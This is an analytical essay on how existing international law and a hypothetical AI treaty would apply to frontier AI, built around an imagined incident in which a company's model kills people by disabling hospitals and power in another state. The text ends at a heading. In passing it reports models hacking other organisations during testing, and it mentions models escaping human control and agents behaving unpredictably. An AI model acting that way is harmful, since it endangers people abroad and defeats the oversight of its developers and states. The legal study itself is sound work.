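# How an AI Treaty Would Fit into Existing International Law

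## What international law applies to AI before any AI treaty exists?

International law is the rules that govern how states deal with one another. States make most of it through treaties and through long-standing practices that they come to treat as obligatory. As of December 2026, they have made no worldwide treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training them. But a government that hosts a leading AI developer still has legal duties to other states and to the people under its authority, and it took on most of those duties before any such model existed.

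Lawyers disagree about how far the duties reach. Much of the disagreement is about which sources can create rules that bind a state.

### Where the rules come from

The usual starting point is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, which decides disputes between states. The article, as reproduced in UC Law SF's *International Law Research Guide*, lists what the judges apply: "international conventions", meaning treaties; international custom, "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law"; and general principles of law. Judges may also use earlier judgments and the writings of scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" of working out what a rule is, not as the source of one.

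In the textbook chapter *The sources of international law*, Crawford treats the list of sources as a kind of entry test. Lawyers may accept a proposed rule as part of international law if a recognised source supports it. For example, a rule that no state may let a company train an AI system that people cannot control may well be wise, but a state that ignores it breaks no law unless a treaty, a custom or a general principle supports the rule.

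Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, means that states regard the practice as legally required or permitted, not merely polite or convenient. It can be hard to establish, as the International Court of Justice (1996) showed in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons (a non-binding but authoritative answer to a legal question from an authorised body). No state had used a nuclear weapon in the fifty years since 1945, and some governments told the Court that this restraint had become a customary ban. Others replied that the circumstances that might justify using the weapons had not arisen. The Court found states "profoundly divided" on what the restraint meant, so it could not find the *opinio juris* needed for a ban.

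General principles matter less than treaties and custom in the debate over AI, and their boundaries are less settled. The International Law Commission is the UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. Under its drafting committee's *General principles of law* (2025), a general principle exists only if the community of nations recognises it. The text covers principles derived from national legal systems and those that may form within the international system.

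### Consent

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties between states, defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party (a "third State") without its consent (United Nations, 1980). Under Article 35, a non-party takes on a duty only if the parties intend to create that duty and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a scholarly commentary on the sister convention for international organisations, calls the consent requirement a fundamental principle of international law and notes that the drafters argued far more about its consequences and exceptions than about the principle itself.

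If every state but one joined a treaty limiting AI training, the treaty would not restrict the one that stayed out. But a rule of customary law binds states generally, including those that never signed a treaty.

A state that wanted to resist limits on frontier AI could also cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, which held that no rules limit the level of a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". Some governments relied on that holding in the nuclear weapons proceedings. Their opponents answered that it concerned the possession of arms, not their use. The Court did not need to settle the point, since the nuclear powers that appeared before it either accepted or did not dispute that law restricted what they could do. An AI dispute might reopen the question, because training a powerful model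 looks more like possessing a weapon than using one, at least until the model causes harm.

### Old rules and new technology

Dias and Sagoo argue in Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* that international law already applies to AI, even though no treaty of general scope drafted in the twentieth century mentions large AI models. Some rules concern a particular technology, such as radio broadcasting, but most concern conduct. The rule against meddling in other states' affairs, for example, applies to a state that uses AI to manipulate a foreign election just as it would to one that used bribes. On this view, international law is "technology neutral", and the task is to interpret general rules for a technology whose speed and scale their drafters did not foresee.

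The strongest authority for the argument is again the International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons opinion. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force without naming any weapon, and the Court concluded that the prohibition applies whatever weapon is used. The Court also considered international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is conducted and whom it protects. Most of that law was older than the bomb, and the diplomats who updated it in 1949 and again in the 1970s had left nuclear weapons aside. The Court held that the rules applied anyway, because they cover past, present and future weapons. Nobody in the proceedings had claimed that nuclear weapons were too new for the law to cover, and Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all accepted that the law of war applied to them.

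The International Court of Justice (2025) addressed a similar question in an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, where it applied the general customary duty to prevent environmental harm to the climate system. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage from one country to another, and not a diffuse process to which everyone contributes.

Existing law covers AI, but the ICJ's reasoning on nuclear weapons shows that general rules can leave the hardest question unanswered. After deciding that nuclear weapons were subject to law, the Court looked for a specific ban on using them and found none in treaties or custom. States had outlawed biological and chemical weapons through dedicated treaties, in 1972 and 1993. The Court thought that the treaties restricting nuclear testing and possession might foreshadow a general ban, but that they did not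 amount to one. It could not decide whether using the weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

Something similar is likely with AI. A state's general duty not to let its territory become a source of serious harm can cover an AI developer, but it does not specify how much computing power should trigger a licence or who may inspect a data centre. Judges cannot supply these details either. The International Court of Justice repeated in 2025 that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down".

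Dias and Sagoo want states first to work out what existing international law requires when applied to AI, whether it leaves gaps, and whether it needs more detail, rather than assume that AI needs a treaty. They also point out that treaties take years, that technology may overtake them, and that negotiators seeking consensus may weaken existing standards. The last risk is real for human rights, where many standards already exist. It is a much weaker objection to a licensing scheme for large training runs, because general international law contains no such scheme to weaken.

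International law mostly binds states, but companies do most AI development. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked in 2022. Individuals can commit international crimes, and companies have what the Just Security essay calls a social responsibility to respect human rights. But international law mostly applies to an AI company indirectly, through the duties of the state where it operates.

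### Three distinctions

When an AI system causes damage abroad, international lawyers use two kinds of rules to work out who is liable. Primary rules set out what states must and must not do. Secondary rules determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what it must do next, such as stopping the conduct and repairing the injury. The International Law Commission (2001) built its articles on state responsibility around this distinction. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and that conduct breaches one of the state's international obligations. A state can also commit a wrongful act by failing to act, because omissions count as conduct.

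The secondary rules apply only where there is a primary rule to breach. Proof that a model killed people in another country establishes injury, but not which obligation anyone broke. States could supply an obligation by agreeing to pay for AI damage even when they had done nothing wrong. Under the Commission's scheme, that agreement would be a primary rule, and a state would become responsible only if it then failed to pay. States may also agree in a treaty on special consequences for a breach, which would replace the ordinary ones.

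Primary rules differ in what counts as compliance. Many are obligations of conduct, which require a state to use the means reasonably available to it to prevent some harm. The state has not broken such a rule merely because the harm occurs. An obligation of result requires the outcome itself. For example, Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. That sounds like a promise to try, but the International Court of Justice, in its nuclear weapons opinion, read it as a duty "to achieve a precise result", namely disarmament, through those negotiations. In 2025 the Court cautioned that the line between the two types is not watertight and that neither is automatically the heavier burden. Still, after a disaster, a state can defend itself by showing how carefully it regulated only if its obligation was one of conduct.

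Finally, binding law differs from soft law, which consists of declarations, principles and resolutions that guide states without legally binding them. A government that ignores a summit declaration on AI may face political consequences, but the secondary rules do not apply. It can be hard to tell which kind of text a government has signed, and the International Law Commission is now working on that problem. In *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) commended the "cautious yet bold" approach of the colleague leading the project. According to the research centre ICLRC, the project aims to help states distinguish the two kinds of agreement without making non-binding ones binding. Soft law can still have legal effects. In 1996 the ICJ accepted that General Assembly resolutions, though not binding, can be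 evidence that a customary rule exists or is emerging.

### The position in December 2026

There is little AI-specific law of the kinds listed in Article 38. No global treaty covers frontier AI. There is one regional framework convention, from the Council of Europe, which needs five ratifications to enter into force, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The many other instruments are mostly soft law. Chesterman reports that a United Nations advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred took part in none.

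### An example treaty and an example incident

With no global treaty to examine, it helps to invent one. There is precedent for this. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, reasoned from an imaginary International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which he modelled on the body that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The example treaty here has five clauses:

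1. **Licences.** Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computation (the "compute threshold") without a licence from their government.
2. **Inspection.** Inspectors may enter data centres and examine developers' code.
3. **Supply ban.** Parties may not supply advanced AI chips or cloud computing to non-parties, and must stop their companies from doing so.
4. **Notice.** A party that learns of a dangerous AI incident must promptly tell the other parties.
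5. **Military coverage.** The treaty applies to military developers as well as civilian ones.

The supply ban is this treaty's sharpest departure from the nuclear bargain of the 1950s, which spread civilian technology widely in exchange for promises not to build weapons. The ban is also an obligation of result, so a party that tried hard to stop chip exports to a non-party but failed would be in breach.

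In the example incident, a private company in State A trains a frontier model. Nobody in State A's government orders an attack, but the model disables hospitals and electricity supplies in State B, and people die.

Both the treaty and the incident are hypothetical. The lack of a government order is the important fact in the incident, because the case against State A would be fairly easy with one. Without one, the case depends heavily on facts the example doesn't specify: what State A's officials knew about the model, what they required of the company, and whether either state had joined an AI treaty.

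The first of the two questions below is about existing law: what State A already owed to State B and to its own population before the model did any damage, who is legally responsible for the deaths, and whether a court could clarify the law in advance. The second is how the example treaty's five clauses would fit, if states adopted it, with the trade, investment, humanitarian and other agreements those states have already signed.

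## Must a state stop AI developed on its territory from harming other states?

Nobody in State A's government ordered the attack in the example incident, so State B's most promising claim is that State A failed to stop a company on its territory from causing it. That claim relies on the no-harm rule, a state's duty under customary international law to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. International courts and tribunals have applied versions of the rule to factory smoke, sea mines and greenhouse gases, but never to AI. As the law stands, State B has a good case over the deaths in its hospitals, but its case would be much weaker if the model had instead swung an election or crashed financial markets there.

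### Smoke, mines and pulp mills

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter's emissions. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), recounts the tribunal's declaration that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another state. The award is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests, because the tribunal was addressing injury by fumes and Canada had already agreed to pay for whatever damage the arbitrators found. Still, the case is a fair match for harm caused by an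 AI company, because a private business did the damage and its home state was held responsible.

The Corfu Channel case concerned naval mines rather than pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Although Britain never proved who had laid the mines, the ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". UNIDIR finds two conditions in the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it.

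In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment beyond their borders, including in areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. It did not find that any state had broken this duty, and did not read the duty as a ban on the weapons.

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between them. In 2010 the Court traced the duty of prevention back to the Corfu Channel formula. It judged Uruguay's conduct by due diligence, a standard that requires reasonable effort but not a guaranteed result. It found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties under a river treaty by failing to inform Argentina before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

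### From harm to risk

Pulp Mills and a later pair of cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua left it unclear whether a careless state breaks the no-harm rule if no harm results. This matters for AI because, if the rule applied only after harm occurred, State B might get compensation but would have no legal ground to object while the model was still in training.

In 2001, the year it finished its better-known articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (ILC) also finished a set devoted to preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under Article 3, the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk of it. Article 2 defines that risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The second category is the important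 one for frontier AI, since it means a government could not dismiss a possible catastrophe merely because most experts thought it unlikely.

The articles apply, though, only to activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission explained in its commentary that it set this limit to keep the project manageable and to leave out harm from states' monetary and economic policies. The limit does not prove that custom permits every other kind of harm. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, so State B could use them only as evidence of what custom requires.

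The ICJ went further in its climate opinion of July 2025. It extended the duty of prevention to the global climate and held that the duty arises from a risk of significant harm. Failing to act on that risk can therefore be an unlawful act "whether that act causes harm or not". In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée calls this a crucial clarification of the earlier cases. A state needs proof of harm to claim compensation, but not to demand that the other state stop the breach.

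Some of the Court's other holdings would also help State B, if they carried over to AI:

- Judges assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. The greater the two together, the more a state must do.
- A state cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other states and private companies contributed to the same danger.
- Climate treaties do not replace the customary duty. By the same logic, the duty would still bind states that stayed out of the example treaty, and those that joined would not escape it by joining.
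- The duty is an *erga omnes* obligation, one that states owe to all states together, so that any of them may object to a breach. A country that the model never touched could complain about State A.

Brunnée infers from the Court's wording that states owe every harm-prevention duty *erga omnes*. Her inference goes further than the Court did, since the Court was discussing the climate system and other parts of the environment. The method for identifying such duties is unsettled enough that the International Law Commission took it up as a new topic in July 2026 (*Daily Bulletin*, 2026).

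A month after the climate opinion, the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on prevention, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). It uses nearly the same definition of risk as the 2001 articles, again including "a low probability of disastrous impacts", and adds long-term impacts. But it protects only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, whereas the 2001 articles protect the territory of other states. It therefore does not cover State B's hospitals and would help State B only indirectly, as a sign that experts still accept the ILC's test for risk. It is not independent support for Brunnée's reading of the climate opinion, because she was one of the resolution's two rapporteurs.

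### The argument for frontier AI

Put as a chain of premises, the case for applying the no-harm rule to State A runs as follows:

1. Every state has a customary duty not to let activities on its territory injure other states.
2. That duty covers dangerous activities in general, not only those that damage the environment.
3. A company training a frontier model in State A is under State A's jurisdiction.
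4. Training or releasing the model creates a risk of significant harm abroad.
5. State A's officials know about the risk, or ought to.
6. State A has reasonable means of reducing it.

If all six hold, State A must make a reasonable effort to reduce the risk, and it breaks the law by not trying.

Jurisdiction is easy to show when the company, its staff and its data centre are all in State A. It is harder to show if the company rents servers in another country or publishes the model for anyone to download. State A cannot recall downloaded copies, but it had authority over the company up to publication, so any duty would have to apply before then.

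The evidence of risk is strongest for cyberattacks. According to the International Bar Association's *AI accountability*, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed that their models inadvertently hacked other organisations during testing. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary of UN talks held in July, lists France, Japan and Brazil among the states worried that AI automates the search for software flaws and speeds up attacks. A government that knows of these disclosures and concerns can hardly claim that it never considered that a model might attack a foreign network. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. State B could also use those warnings as evidence of what State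 A's officials had heard before the disaster.

State A could answer that the ICJ had indisputable scientific evidence of the danger from climate change, and that there is no such evidence for AI. That is a fair point about the more speculative risks, such as a model escaping human control. But the Court also accepted that where harm could be serious or irreversible, a state may not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks", and the evidence on hacking already meets that standard.

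The argument is most likely to fail on the claim that the duty extends beyond the environment. In that claim's favour, the Corfu Channel case concerned naval mines, and the ICJ has traced the environmental duty to the principle in that case. It would also be strange if a state had to guard against a modest risk to a foreign river but could ignore a larger risk to patients in a foreign hospital.

However, the ICJ has never said that the duty to act on mere *risk* applies outside environmental law. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026), Penelope Ridings, who leads the ILC's study of due diligence, leaves open whether the climate opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or whether the Court meant something narrower.

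The argument that a state must stop AI developed on its territory from harming other states draws on two lines of cases. Corfu Channel protects any right of another state, but it concerned mines that were already in the water and that Albania knew about. The environmental cases require states to take precautions before anything has gone wrong, but they protect only the environment. To hold State A responsible for lax oversight before the attack, a judge would have to combine Corfu Channel's broad protection with the environmental cases' duty to take precautions. There are good reasons to do so, but no court has done it yet.

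### Four kinds of harm

How much this gap matters depends on what the model does.

A power failure, which is close to the example incident, is the harm that fits best. The attack arrives as data, but its effects are physical: hospital wards go dark and ventilators stop. State A could argue that the 2001 articles require something physical to cross the border, as the smoke did at Trail, but that seems weak when people have died. State B can also point to the rule against intervention, which, as Just Security's essay on AI governance notes, forbids states to orchestrate malicious cyber operations against critical sectors. That rule binds State A directly only if State A is behind the operation, but it helps to show that State B has a right to be free of such attacks, as the Corfu Channel formula requires.

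Suppose instead that a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen. Disease is physical harm, so if the terrorist releases the pathogen in State A and it spreads to State B, the no-harm rule covers the case about as well as it covers smoke. The case is harder if the terrorist works in a third country with a model built in State A. The third country then has its own duty, which under the climate opinion would not excuse State A. But the Court had in mind many emitters adding to one problem, not a criminal who deliberately misuses someone else's product. State B would need to show that this kind of misuse was foreseeable when State A let the company release the model.

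A financial collapse falls outside the 2001 articles, which require physical consequences. Corfu Channel doesn't obviously help, because State B would have to identify which of its rights the collapse violated. Governments often damage one another's economies by raising interest rates or imposing tariffs, and no general rule forbids it. State B would have a stronger case if the model had broken into its central bank and destroyed the records, since it could then complain of interference with a government function. It would have very little legal basis for a claim if AI trading systems had merely caused a panic.

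Election manipulation has no physical consequences either, but here State B can point to a right, because the non-intervention rule protects a country's choice of government from outside coercion. If a foreign government ran the campaign on State A's servers and State A knew, the Corfu Channel formula would apply fairly directly. If a private group ran it without government backing, State A could reply that non-intervention binds only states, so nobody had violated State B's rights. Lawyers also disagree about whether persuasion, even when dishonest, amounts to coercion.

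### The dispute over cyberspace

States have argued for more than a decade about the very similar question of whether a government must stop hackers who operate from its territory.

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a voluntary norm for this situation. If a state knows that someone is using its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts through information and communications technology, it should not allow this. A successor group explained the norm in a 2021 report. According to UNIDIR's summary of that report, a state "knows" about an operation if it is aware of it or has received notice in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it need not monitor everything that happens on its networks.

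Governments that consider the norm only voluntary point out that it is labelled voluntary and uses the word "should". The United States wrote in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed for a general obligation of due diligence. The United Kingdom argued the same year that states' description of the norm as non-binding showed that no specific customary rule for cyberspace had yet formed. This argument is serious because the experts could have called the norm law in 2015 and did not.

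The Netherlands took the opposite view in 2019, that due diligence is an obligation in its own right and that a state commits a wrongful act by breaching it. The African Union's 2024 common position also treats due diligence as binding. On this view, the ICJ laid down the duty in 1949 for all uses of a state's territory, and a voluntary norm on the same subject adds guidance without replacing it. The experts accepted in 2021 that their norms do not alter states' existing obligations.

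The two camps mostly disagree about who has to prove what. The United States and the United Kingdom want evidence that states accept the duty for cyberspace specifically, while the Netherlands starts from a general duty and would want evidence of an exception. The Dutch approach fits better with the ICJ's nuclear weapons opinion, in which the court did not ask whether states had accepted each general rule for nuclear weapons in particular. If the American and British approach is right, the argument that the duty covers AI is hard to sustain, because there is even less state practice on frontier AI than on hacking.

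Later negotiations have not settled the matter. Digital Watch, a digital policy news service, reported that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that a draft text from a five-year UN process did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed basic questions as open, including the duty's legal status, how much a state must know and how serious the harm must be.

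Even if the Dutch view clearly prevailed, State B would get only part of what it needs. The cyber norm concerns operations already under way. In the example incident, it would require State A to help shut the model down once State B had reported the attack, but it would not obviously require State A to have tested the model a year earlier.

### The International Law Commission's study

The ILC added "due diligence in international law" to its programme in 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts reports for the others to debate. She presented her first report (A/CN.4/792) on 29 June 2026, and the ILC discussed it until 7 July. The ILC had to consider whether due diligence is a separate duty or only a standard for judging whether a state has complied with another duty.

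Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, finds support for treating due diligence both as a free-standing duty and as a standard for meeting other duties. The free-standing duty is older and appears in Corfu Channel. By the early 2000s most scholars preferred to treat due diligence as a standard, which left states so much discretion that some people thought it meant very little. Then governments began to publish their views on cyberspace, and many of them returned to the Corfu Channel wording. The ICJ's climate opinion described due diligence as a standard of conduct, but the Court was dealing with a duty it had already confirmed, so it did not need to decide whether due diligence could also stand alone.

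One of the precedents Ridings cites, the Alabama Claims arbitration of 1872, closely resembles an AI dispute. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built vessels that the Confederacy used to raid Union shipping, and the British government did too little to stop them. The arbitrators found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence and ordered it to pay $15.5 million. But Britain and the United States had agreed to this standard in a treaty before the arbitration, and Britain had insisted that it was not the law when the ships sailed. The case therefore shows that states can agree to hold a government responsible for failing to restrain private manufacturers, but it is weaker evidence that international law requires this without such an agreement.

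The members of the Commission did not resolve the question in July. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, agreed with Ridings that it was too early for a categorical answer. He also warned against using environmental law, where the case law is richest, as a template for other fields, which is a reason for caution in applying the climate opinion to AI. The International Law Association, a separate body, tried to study due diligence across all fields but gave up because it could not find a workable method.

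If due diligence is a free-standing duty, State B can invoke it whenever State A carelessly lets a company injure State B's rights. State B would still have to say which rights count, a problem Ridings herself raises. If due diligence is only a standard for judging whether a state has met some other duty, State B must first identify that duty.

Oyarzábal suggests a framework that would make the choice less important. He would treat no-harm as the general rule, the duty of prevention as its application to the environment, and due diligence as the test of whether a state has complied with that duty. The threshold of significant harm and the requirement of an environmental impact assessment would then belong to the duty of prevention, while the general rule could cover other dangers, including AI. State B would still need to establish how far the no-harm rule extends and what care it requires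 outside the environmental context. Governments began debating the Commission's work in the UN General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October 2026, and Ridings has yet to produce her second report.

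## How much care would a state hosting AI developers owe?

If a court decided that the no-harm rule covers frontier AI, it would compare what the host state did with what a reasonable government in its position would have done, because due diligence is a standard of effort. For a rich country hosting a frontier developer, that probably means testing the most capable models before release and having the legal power to stop a dangerous one. No court has said this about AI, and the case for it relies heavily on analogies with environmental law.

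### What raises and lowers the standard

Samantha Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a course of lectures at the Hague Academy, divides the test into two steps. A court first asks what any competent government would have done. This minimum is the same for every state, and it includes having a legal system and enough officials to monitor dangerous activities. The court then adjusts for the circumstances, and Besson lists six that matter:

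- what the state knew, or should have known, about the risk
- its capacity to act
- its control over the source of the danger
- how likely the harm was
- how severe the harm would be
- how vulnerable the victims were

A government has no duty to act on a risk that it neither knew nor should have known about. Once it knows or should know of the risk, its duty increases with its knowledge.

Limited capacity will rarely excuse a state that hosts frontier developers, because most such states are wealthy. State A might have money but no officials who can evaluate a model. That shortage would limit what it could do in the first year or two, but it would be a weak excuse later, since the ICJ has said that limited means cannot justify undue delay.

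A state has the most control over its own territory and less where its only link is a company's nationality. If State A's developer trained its model in a data centre in a third country, both states would owe some care, because the third country would have control over the building and State A would have control over the company.

The likelihood and severity of the harm raise the standard of care in the example incident, because human life was in danger. The vulnerability of hospital patients may raise it further, although that factor comes mainly from human rights law and a court might not apply it to a claim between states.

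State A could not defend itself by showing that it had been just as careless about its own hospitals. According to Besson, the modern standard of care has an objective minimum. International tribunals once judged the treatment of foreigners by a standard from Roman law, under which people owed others only the care they took of their own affairs.

Due diligence does not make a state liable for every harm, and it cannot impose a disproportionate burden. Besson warns against judging proportionality by a cost-benefit calculation, because the standard exists to protect states as equals. With AI, such a calculation might let State A weigh its own economic gains from a model against deaths in State B.

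### Why the ICJ called the climate standard "stringent"

In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ described the diligence that states owe the climate system as "stringent". Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads this as an elevated form of due diligence. Judges normally decide what diligence requires case by case, but the Court said that the character of a risk can justify a general standard. It thought climate change was such a risk because science had established the danger beyond dispute, and because the danger was urgent and universal, since every state contributes to it and is affected by it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) had taken a similar position in 2024.

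Frontier AI probably doesn't qualify on the same grounds. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of the climate panel whose reports the Court treated as the best available science. The UN has announced a scientific panel on AI, which might eventually fill that role. Also, only a few states host frontier developers, so not all states contribute to the risk. This is a good reason to expect more care from those few, though it differs from the Court's reason.

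State B may not need the "stringent" standard. Ordinary due diligence already requires more care as harm becomes more likely or more severe, so a model that could shut down hospitals would call for a high standard of care. The stringent standard would mostly change what State B has to prove. If it covered all frontier AI, State B could rely on it without showing how dangerous this particular model looked before the disaster.

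### What a large training run would require

The ICJ distinguishes between a state's duty to act against a danger and its duty to follow certain procedures, and a state can breach either one. Under the first duty, the Court expects a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, so a strict AI statute that nobody enforced would not be enough. The Court also expects the system to cover private companies as well as public bodies, and Foster calls the regulation of private actors the "golden thread" of the climate opinion.

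Suppose a company in State A plans a training run larger than any before it. State A would first have to find out what could go wrong. In the Pulp Mills case, the ICJ held that a state does not exercise due diligence if it lets a risky industrial project go ahead without an environmental impact assessment. The court later extended this requirement to other activities that might do significant harm across a border. International law leaves the contents of the assessment largely to each state.

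The pulp-mill procedure does not fit AI well. An engineer can estimate a mill's discharge from its design, but developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A single assessment before training would therefore miss a lot, and State A would need to repeat it during training and before release. Waiting until release would be too late, because developers have disclosed models hacking other organisations during testing.

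The assessment should also cover what happens to the model after training. The ICJ said that climate assessments may have to include a project's downstream effects. Foster reports that two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, took this to mean that a government licensing fossil fuel production must consider the burning of the fuel. By the same reasoning, State A should consider what customers and criminals would do with the model, as well as what happens in the data centre. The Court accepted general procedures for whole categories of activity, with individual assessments for particularly significant projects, so State A could reserve individual assessments for the largest training runs.

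State A might also have to issue licences. The ILC's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm call for prior authorisation of hazardous activities. The ICJ's wording is looser, and a state could probably satisfy it without a formal licence if officials could supervise a run and stop it by other means. The example treaty's compute threshold would make this duty specific.

The duty to notify is harder to apply to AI. Under the ILC's articles, a state must inform the countries that a project is likely to affect, send them the technical information it has, and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the project. For a project on a river, those countries are the neighbours, but a general-purpose model could affect almost any country. Six months is also a long time in AI development. The articles also let a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its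 national security, which might cover most of what State B would want to know.

The climate opinion offers a more workable test. States must notify and consult other states when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and working out the right precautions requires involving them. If State A's testers discovered that a model could break into software used in State B's hospitals, State B would have to know to fix the software. A duty to notify makes most sense in cases like this, where the warning is specific and the other country can act on it.

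Finally, the ICJ found that states have a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment. The duty doesn't require them to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts towards some form of collective action. If it extended to AI, State A could lawfully decline to join the example treaty but not refuse all discussion of the risks. Whether the duty does extend to AI is uncertain, although the Court traced it partly to the UN Charter, which isn't limited to the environment.

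State A would also have to watch what other governments do. When it judges diligence, the ICJ takes account of current standards, including non-binding ones, and expects states to use readily available technology. Once several governments routinely test models for hacking ability, a wealthy state that does not test them will find that hard to justify.

### Acting before the science is settled

Some of the dangers of frontier AI are speculative, and State A might prefer to wait for proof. The precautionary principle addresses that situation. Under its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle doesn't require them to ban everything that nobody has proved safe.

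Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a binding rule of customary law or only a sensible policy. The ICJ has avoided choosing, and its term, the "precautionary approach or principle", reflects the disagreement. In 2010 it said only that precaution might be relevant to interpreting a treaty. In the climate opinion it used precaution to interpret other rules, but said it is not a standalone obligation under the climate treaties.

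A dispute about deep-sea mining had already produced a way around the problem. The Pacific island state of Nauru was sponsoring a company that wanted to work on the international seabed, and feared that an accident might leave it liable for more than it could pay. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which manages mining there, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS what a sponsoring state owes. The Chamber's answer was its first decision and, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), was unanimous.

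In its 2011 opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the ITLOS Chamber called precaution "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence". A sponsoring state that ignored plausible signs of danger would therefore breach that obligation. On this reasoning, any state that owes due diligence also owes precaution, so it matters much less whether precaution is a customary rule in its own right.

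AI development is closely similar, because a government backs a private company in a new and poorly understood activity that could cause more damage than anyone could pay for. French (2011), in *From the Depths*, thought that the opinion mattered for general international law, not just the seabed. The ICJ adopted the Chamber's reasoning in 2025, but for the duty to prevent environmental harm, so State B would still need to persuade a court to apply it to AI.

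### Machines that surprise their makers

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that a "patchwork" of existing duties already requires diligence over AI. They wrote the chapter in July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They want governments to assess a system throughout its life and to have an independent body audit it, ideally the one that licenses it. They also suggest fail-safe mechanisms that let a human operator take over. They think human oversight counts as diligence only if the human actually reduces the risk, since people tend to defer to machines.

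Some of their advice is outdated. They say that states should avoid using a machine-learning system if nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions, and should perhaps return to older, rule-based programs. That would rule out every frontier model. Due diligence requires only reasonable measures, which do not obviously include avoiding all such models.

Their more useful argument is that AI systems are widely known to behave unpredictably in situations they were not trained for, so a government cannot plead surprise when one does. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, is less confident about this. The article concerns AI agents, which are systems that can act with little supervision, for example by writing and running code. The Partnership says states "arguably" owe care over agents developed on their territory, whether an agent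 malfunctions or somebody misuses it. But it also warns that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

The disagreement is largely about how precisely someone must have foreseen the harm. Many people could have predicted that a capable agent might break into other people's networks, even though nobody could have predicted that this model would cut the power to a particular hospital on a particular night. It seems right to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, because the duty would be nearly useless for any new technology if a court insisted on foresight of the exact event.

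### State A with testing and without it

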